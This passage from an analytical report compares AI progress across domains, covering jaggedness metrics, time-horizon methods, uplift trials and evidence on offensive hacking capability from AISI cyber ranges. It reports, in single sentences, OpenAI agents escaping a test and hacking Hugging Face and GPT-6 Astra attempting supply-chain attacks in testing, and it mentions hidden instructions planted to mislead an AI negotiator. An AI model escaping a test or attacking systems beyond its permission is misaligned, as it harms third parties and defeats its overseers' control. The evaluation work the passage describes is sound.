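| Physical work | Almost none | A great deal | Almost none | Some, such as meeting in person |

These rough judgements suggest that how fast AI improves at a task depends mainly on whether the task involves software, and only partly on whether it is dangerous or protective. AI should get better at both attacking and repairing programs faster than it gets better at making pathogens or negotiating peace. The most worrying combination is a software danger that only an agreement between governments can contain, because all the conditions for fast improvement hold for the danger and very few hold for the protection.

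### Will the unevenness last?

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that AI's weak spots may persist as models improve, although many people in AI expect them to disappear. "Jaggedness" is the usual word for the way AI excels at some tasks and fails at others that seem no harder to a person. Toner gives the example of models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

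Toner accepts that AI may eventually do almost everything better than people, but she argues that the order in which it gains abilities matters in the meantime, and that several causes of uneven progress look likely to last. Three of these are that some results are hard to check, some work is physical, and some tasks depend on context. A programmer can paste a program into an AI model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown relies on knowing which guidance is out of date, which of several awkward online systems to use and whom to ask for an exception. Mediators depend on similar unwritten knowledge.

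The last cause is that AI faces deliberate opposition in some fields. Nobody tries to make AI fail when a scientist uses it for research, but a foreign ministry that used it in negotiations would face opponents with good reason to mislead it, for instance by planting hidden instructions in a document. AI models have become harder to trick, but Toner expects such opposition to remain a greater obstacle in some fields than in others.

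However, general ability does seem to carry over to new domains. A model that learns from maths and programming how to break a problem into steps and catch its own mistakes can do the same with a legal contract. Models that score well in one domain also usually score well in others.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure whether models are becoming more even. They express a model's result on each test as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, $z_i$, and cap extreme values, for instance at 3. The jaggedness index is the spread of those results over $N$ tests, where $\bar z$ is their average:

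$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}.$$

An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people on every test. In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a maths test and −1.02 on a visual reasoning test, which gives an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, and its index fell to 0.91. Visual reasoning improved more than maths, which narrowed the gap between them, as the critics of Toner's view would expect.

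Two tests are too few to settle the matter, and Morris and colleagues give the numbers only to illustrate the method. The maths test has just 15 questions, so a perfect score would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. A model with far greater mathematical ability would get the same score and look just as even. The cap at 3 could hide similar differences on harder tests. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers may make models more uneven, while more or different text in the first stage of training may make them less uneven.

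Carry-over between skills also does not guarantee that they improve at the same speed. If a year of progress makes a model ten times better at hacking and twice as good at mediation, both skills have improved but the gap between them has grown. Toner seems right to expect this unevenness to last for some time, though the weak spots will probably move as developers find ways to train for them. She concludes that people who hope to use AI for safety research or for defence against hacking and disease should push that work forward now, because if they wait for better models, AI may still do it badly.

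### When AI does the AI research

Toner says that AI that does AI research could prove her wrong. Some people expect it to fix whatever AI is still bad at. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success and gives companies a competitive edge. AI companies also have unmatched data on how they do this research. These are almost the same conditions that make AI improve quickly at hacking.

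Progress is uneven even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Both tasks are entirely digital, so a task can be hard for AI even when it involves no physical work.

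Even so, the agents are improving quickly. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better delegation could explain part of the rise. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment. This fits the pattern of slower progress where feedback is slow, since it can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good one.

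Automated AI research would widen the differences if it mainly improves what is already easy to measure. The best outside evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, although Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

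The gap between two skills could depend heavily on whether such a speed-up reaches both, as an invented example shows. Suppose hacking skill doubles every four months and mediation skill every eight, so hacking grows 8-fold in a year and mediation 2.8-fold. If hacking then improves 1.9 times as fast and mediation does not speed up, hacking grows 52-fold in a year while mediation still grows 2.8-fold. If both speed up equally, mediation grows 7.2-fold, but the ratio between the two skills still grows faster than before, because more progress fits into each year. To keep the ratio growing no faster than it did before the speed-up, mediation would have to improve 2.8 times as fast as before.

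The effect would be stronger still in an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI researchers, and years of progress happen within months. Whether this can happen depends partly on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, $r$. After full automation, better AI means more research labour, but each advance becomes harder to find. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. One analysis of past data gives central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9.

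If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stress that limited computing power, limited data or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent this. Even if it did happen, a two-week laboratory test would still take two weeks. A biologist can now run 26 such tests in a row in a year, but would have time for only two while AI made as much progress as it now makes in a year. This is the asymmetric acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and slow domains, whether dangerous or protective, would fall behind faster ones.

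Automated researchers could also narrow the differences by building what the slower domains lack, such as better simulations of negotiations, graders trained on the judgement of experienced diplomats, or robots that run laboratory tests without supervision. This would help only if developers assigned them that work, and market demand gives companies little reason to do so for mediation or arms inspection. But companies can redirect their research when they want to. OpenAI estimates that the effort its researchers put into safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. It attributes the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work, and the aftermath of an incident in July, when its own AI agents got out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

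## How can progress in different domains be compared?

Showing that AI is improving faster at hacking than at negotiation requires a measure that means the same thing in both domains. Benchmark scores, the most common measure of AI ability, do not meet this requirement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers usually report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. That percentage depends on which tasks the designers chose as well as on how good the model is.

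Benchmark scores are hard to compare across domains because they depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. A model that can do all the easy tasks in a domain and none of the hard ones scores 80% on a benchmark with 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, but 20% on a benchmark with 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. Guessing also distorts the comparison. Random guessing scores about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, but 0% on a task that requires breaking into a server.

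Changes in the percentage are no easier to compare. A rise from 50% to 60% could come from a small improvement if many tasks lay just beyond the model's reach, or from a large one if few did. A model that already scores 98% can gain at most two points, however much it improves. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Showing how much would require a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale.

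Researchers have four main ways to improve on raw percentage scores. They can compare a model with human experts, convert its score into a time horizon, measure how much it helps people, or have it compete against an opponent.

### Comparison with human experts

The simplest method is to give people with the relevant skills the same tasks as the model and see whether the model does better or worse. This requires enough qualified people, working with the same instructions and tools as the model. Human performance can serve as a reference point in almost every domain, so researchers can ask whether AI overtook experts at hacking before it did at mediation.

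Whether AI models match human experts depends on who counts as an expert and what the work is. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two models that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

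Both results can be right. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its human testers are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task with little context, as a new hire would. Epoch's employees, by contrast, know what their colleagues want and what the organisation has already tried. A model can therefore outperform a skilled professional who is new to a project and still do worse than someone who already works on it.

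Experts also outperform beginners by much more in some domains than in others. If experienced mediators do only slightly better than beginners, a model might overtake them while it is still bad at mediation. A model that passed the experts in hacking and in mediation on the same day would therefore not necessarily be equally useful for both. The date also doesn't show how fast a model is improving. The jaggedness index counts how many standard deviations a model is from the human average. This gives more information than a single date, but one standard deviation may be a trivial difference in a domain where everyone performs alike and a huge one where people vary.

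### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced a scale for measuring the speed of AI progress. The paper rates 170 software and research tasks by how long each takes a skilled person, from about a second to 16 hours. It then estimates each model's 50% horizon, the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, from the model's results. The method needs many tasks of widely different lengths, a human completion time for each, a reliable way to score the results, and some tasks that the model still fails.

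The version that METR uses to compare domains assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

$$\text{success} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp\big(-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon in the same units. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly success depends on task length, and $c$ is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is 0.25 for a question with four options and 0 for most practical tasks. The base-2 logarithms count doublings, so going from one hour to two matters as much as going from ten to twenty.

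If $c$ is 0 and the task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the success rate is 50%. With a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. The table shows the result for a model with an eight-hour horizon, next to an invented domain in which task length hardly affects success.

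| Human time for the task | Success if β = 0.6 | Success if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 54% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 52% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 51% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 49% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 48% |

A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes, but the formula also gives the horizon at higher rates. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so $0.6 \times \log_2(h/t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Then $\log_2(h/t)$ is about 2.31 and $h/t$ is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

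For 99% success the same formula gives three minutes, but that figure is unreliable. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks of each length. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of errors, because if 2% were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

A gap between domains on this scale can also be converted into a delay. Suppose the horizon for using a computer with a mouse and screen is 50 times shorter than the horizon for programming, and both double every four months. Since $\log_2 50$ is 5.6, computer use needs 5.6 doublings, or 22.6 months, to reach programming's current level, so it is about two years behind. If its horizon doubled only every eight months, reaching that level would take almost four years, and the gap would widen in the meantime.

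The term "time horizon" does not refer to how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. They also don't succeed half the time on every task near their horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

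### Results in software and other domains

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the estimate with a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so changing the tasks made recent progress look about a quarter faster.

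The newest estimate, reported by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, is faster again, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50% horizons of public models reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same update as showing that models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The two figures are compatible because, with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at about 42% of 40-hour tasks.

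Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published by METR in July 2025, seems to be the first comparison of this kind across many domains. Kwa and Cheng ran no new tests and used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some information about how long the tasks take people. Where they had only a model's overall score, they assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. For example, if a benchmark had equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, a model that scored 50% would have a horizon of one hour.

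Programming, maths contests and science questions had similar time horizons, roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks were therefore not unusual. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of this gap, since they accounted for 75% of the failures examined in one computer-use benchmark.

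Self-driving improved much more slowly. Kwa and Cheng measured Tesla's driving software with a different method and found a doubling time of about 20 months. In that time, a skill that doubles every four months improves 32-fold. Kwa and Cheng found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the doubling times differed by up to a factor of ten.

This is good evidence that AI can improve at very different speeds in different domains, but weak evidence about dangerous and protective capabilities. The science questions included some biology, but none of the nine benchmarks tested laboratory work, diplomacy or arms control. Kwa and Cheng suggested tests of hacking and laboratory protocols as future experiments, and researchers have since published time horizons for hacking. Kwa and Cheng also warned that benchmark designers may prefer domains where they expect progress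 soon, which would make slow domains harder to notice.

Some of the human times were rough guesses. For one maths contest, the three hours of the exam were divided among the questions on the assumption that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For another set of maths problems, Kwa timed himself. Errors in these estimates matter more for the exact figures than for the difference between 4 months and 20.

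### How far to trust a time horizon

A time horizon is hard to measure once a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR eventually warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its harder tasks of November 2026 raise that limit, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates, because few people have done the tasks.

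*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times affect the level of models' time horizons much more than their growth rate. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

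If all the human times in a domain are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time doesn't change. The estimated delay between two domains is less reliable. With a doubling time of four months, an error by a factor of 2.3 in one domain shifts it by almost five months, so the 23-month delay in the computer-use example could be anywhere from 18 to 27 months.

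ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and models have progressed faster than the trend suggests. The choice of statistical method also affects the measured rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, which makes progress look slightly slower.

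A more basic problem is that doubling the horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. The usual formula assumes that each doubling of the time $t$ a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced $\log_2 t$ with a curve $f(\log_2 t)$ that is the same for all models, and estimated its shape from the data.

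They found that the curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve was also better than the straight line at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to, on all 12 measures they tried.

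Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and their estimates for the strongest models nearly match METR's. The flat stretch is a bigger problem for comparisons between domains. While models are crossing a flat stretch, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon, so progress in a domain could look unusually fast when its models are improving at an ordinary pace. Nobody knows whether negotiation or biology has such stretches, or whether software has another beyond 30 hours.

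Real work may also be much harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their models succeed at tasks employees assign. At 80% success, the real-world horizons are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, according to Faisal. Naam estimates that METR's method would give the same models horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

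The size of this gap is uncertain, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from an index of benchmark scores. Employees may also assign some tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would never exceed 80%. But a large gap is still very plausible, since METR itself has found that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. If the gap is larger in diplomacy than in hacking, a comparison based only on benchmarks will overstate how close the protective capability is to being useful.

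### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with AI, rather than what AI achieves by itself. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task, but only one group may use the AI model. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups' results is probably due to the model. These trials are especially useful in laboratory biology, where a model can give advice but a person has to do the physical work.

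Uplift can be expressed in several ways. Suppose 20% of people can complete a dangerous task without AI and 40% with it, while in a protective task the success rate rises from 60% to 80%. Both success rates rise by 20 percentage points. AI doubles successes in the dangerous task and raises them by only a third in the protective one, but it halves failures in the protective task and cuts them by only a quarter in the dangerous one. The number of successes matters most for the risk of an attack, while the number of failures probably matters most for a safety inspection.

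Trials also need a lot of people. With 50 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a gain of 20 points runs from about 2 to 38 points. Comparing the uplift in two domains is even harder, since both estimates have errors of this size. Researchers can feasibly recruit hundreds of volunteers for a day of programming, but there are few experienced ceasefire mediators in the world.

Results also go out of date quickly. If software horizons double every 3.6 months, then by the end of a six-month trial the newest models have a horizon about three times as long as that of the model tested. By then, the comparison group may also have started using AI in ordinary search engines and office software, which makes the uplift look smaller even if the newest model is more capable.

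It is also becoming difficult to measure how much time AI saves. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes any measure based on time per task unreliable. A job may take three hours by the clock but only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. Researchers therefore cannot simply convert a longer time horizon into uplift. They would also need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. Kwa points out that when AI needs help less often, each failure may take longer to sort out.

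### Head-to-head contests

When no one can define a correct answer, researchers can still have two models compete and see which one wins. The usual way to summarise many contests is an Elo rating, which chess players also use. If two competitors have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. The chance of winning follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the time-horizon formula, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's length. Contests can therefore be used without measuring how long tasks take humans, as long as there is a rule for deciding who won.

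However, the ratings are relative. If every model in a contest improved equally, each would win as often as before and no rating would change, so organisers have to keep some old models in the pool to detect progress. Ratings from different games are also not comparable. In a game where luck plays a large part, even a much better player wins only slightly more than half the time, so a large gain in skill adds few points.

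Unlike the other methods, contests can set a dangerous capability directly against a protective one. Suppose one AI model attacks a computer network while another defends it, and the attacker gets in 30% of the time. If both sides then switch to newer models and the attacker gets in 45% of the time, attack has gained on defence. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether an hour of attacking equals an hour of defending. The result does depend on the rules, such as how much computing power each side has and whether the defender gets time to prepare. Contests also can't compare capabilities that don't directly oppose each other, such as designing pathogens and drafting treaties.

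### Why negotiation and judgement are harder to measure

The time-horizon method treats difficulty as a fixed property of a task, but in a negotiation it depends on the other party. Suppose a seller will accept any price above $100 and the buyer would pay up to $200. An AI model negotiating for the buyer might pay $110 if the seller is in a hurry and $180 if the seller has another offer. Researchers can use the same simulated seller every time, but a model may then just learn that seller's habits. According to Kwa, none of METR's tasks at the start of 2026 involved repeated interaction with a person.

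The price is also the wrong measure of coordination. If a buyer's agent improves from paying $180 to paying $110, it moves $70 from the seller to the buyer without making an agreement more likely or better for both. Researchers would need to know how often the parties reach a deal when one is possible, how much they gain together, and whether they keep to the deal.

Human time is an especially poor measure of difficulty for coordination tasks. METR asks its human testers to finish as quickly as possible, but the quickest way to finish a negotiation is to accept the first offer, and a skilled negotiator may wait for better terms. A peace process can last two years mainly because the parties meet once a month and are waiting for an election. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. Monthly meetings are different because each depends on the last,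 but it would still be strange to count the weeks between them as work.

If length does not predict difficulty, the formula gives almost meaningless horizons. Suppose a model succeeds at 55% of one-hour negotiations. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is about 76 minutes, and raising its success rate to 60% would increase the horizon to 96 minutes. With a slope of 0.05, the same small change would increase the horizon from 16 hours to 276 hours, so a few lucky results could look like a major advance in AI diplomacy.

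Kwa and Cheng had this problem with questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, so they left video out of the main comparison. They also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time humans needed for a task only weakly predicted whether AI would succeed, across a broad range of jobs. METR's software tasks may be unusually well suited to the method.

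Comparison is also difficult because people disagree about what a good result is. METR faced this problem when it added tasks that require judgement to its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

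AI models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas it rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These labels rank the models, but they can't show whether judgement is improving at half the speed of programming or a tenth of it, and METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend. For mediation, panels of experienced diplomats could rate transcripts without knowing whether the mediator was a person or an AI. This would show whether newer models are better than older ones and how they compare with human mediators, but not how many months they take to become twice as good.

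## How fast are AI's weapons and hacking capabilities advancing?

Hacking is the dangerous capability with the strongest public evidence of rapid progress. The length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every five months, and in late 2026 two models took over a test network that experts had built to be secure. In biology, AI models overtook PhD-level experts on written questions in 2024, but AI gave beginners only modest help in the largest public laboratory trial. The main public assessments contain little about nuclear and conventional weapons.

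### Time horizons for hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by time horizon, the estimated length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The tasks require finding and exploiting weaknesses in small test systems. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, as of February 2026 this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was a doubling every 8 months. The newer estimate implies 5.9-fold growth per year, compared with 2.8-fold under the earlier one.

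Much of the difference between the two estimates could come from the periods they cover. The newer one starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, so it leaves out the slower early years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also gives a doubling time of about eight months, uses data going back to early 2023, and AISI treats the figure as an upper bound. The shorter doubling time therefore does not mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February.

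Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also gets 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks over a similar period. But two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than expected from this trend. When AISI published their results, it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

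These models' time horizons are very uncertain because the test has few tasks hard enough to challenge them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI also has few human timings for those six tasks. It timed experts on a little over a third of the whole set and relies on estimates for the rest.

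AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap makes old and new models comparable, but the capped results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under the cap but solved it on every attempt without it. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so hacking ability may be growing faster than the capped results suggest.

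### Attacks on whole networks

Most of these tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many computers. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

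AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

However, the model started with access to each network, no security staff or software tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

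AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger access controls and software that automatically looks for attacks on individual computers, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

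| Test network | Defences | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Automated only | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Automated only | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
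| Zero Energy | Automated only | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in its title is presumably the fastest run, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be a large change from a model that always failed.

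Zorz also lists reasons why Zero Energy was easier than a well-run company's network. No person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. But a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have produced better results.

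Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives sceptics a stronger argument, because it suggests that current models may be far better at getting into a network than at staying hidden there. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the company's simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of its tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But the model scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model, and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Evasion matters most where a security team is watching, and Zero Energy had none.

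Irregular still thinks GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review Zero Energy's design, calls the latest progress a major step change in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That description seems right for organisations whose systems nobody watches closely at night or at weekends, which is probably most of them.

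OpenAI also changed its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model meets if it can, for example, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI released the model as its first Critical one after it had found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself.

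### Was Mythos Preview a real jump?

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to limit access to selected organisations. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked similar partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

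Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Attackers also need to find flaws, and Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in that skill. The number of serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for finding flaws, so the rise may be mostly due to people searching harder.

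In one counterexample, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and older models seem to have found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found there.

So Mythos Preview was a real jump, but mainly in exploiting flaws. That probably helps attackers more than the people who maintain software, because maintainers benefit most from finding flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. It still helps maintainers somewhat, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real. The newest results leave little room to measure further progress with the same tests. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview had stood out a few months earlier.

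### From test results to real attacks

A hacking skill becomes more dangerous when anyone can use it without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best closed models with open-weight models, which people can download, modify and run on their own computers. The open models performed about as well as closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

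The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Price matters because a model gets further in an attack when it uses more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on AISI's two older ranges and finds that each doubling of that computing power adds a similar amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

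If the delay stays at 4 to 7 months, downloadable models will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027, but this is far from certain. AISI warned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps of April 2026. In the same round of tests, the best closed models were still well ahead on The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, according to The Decoder, while GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5.

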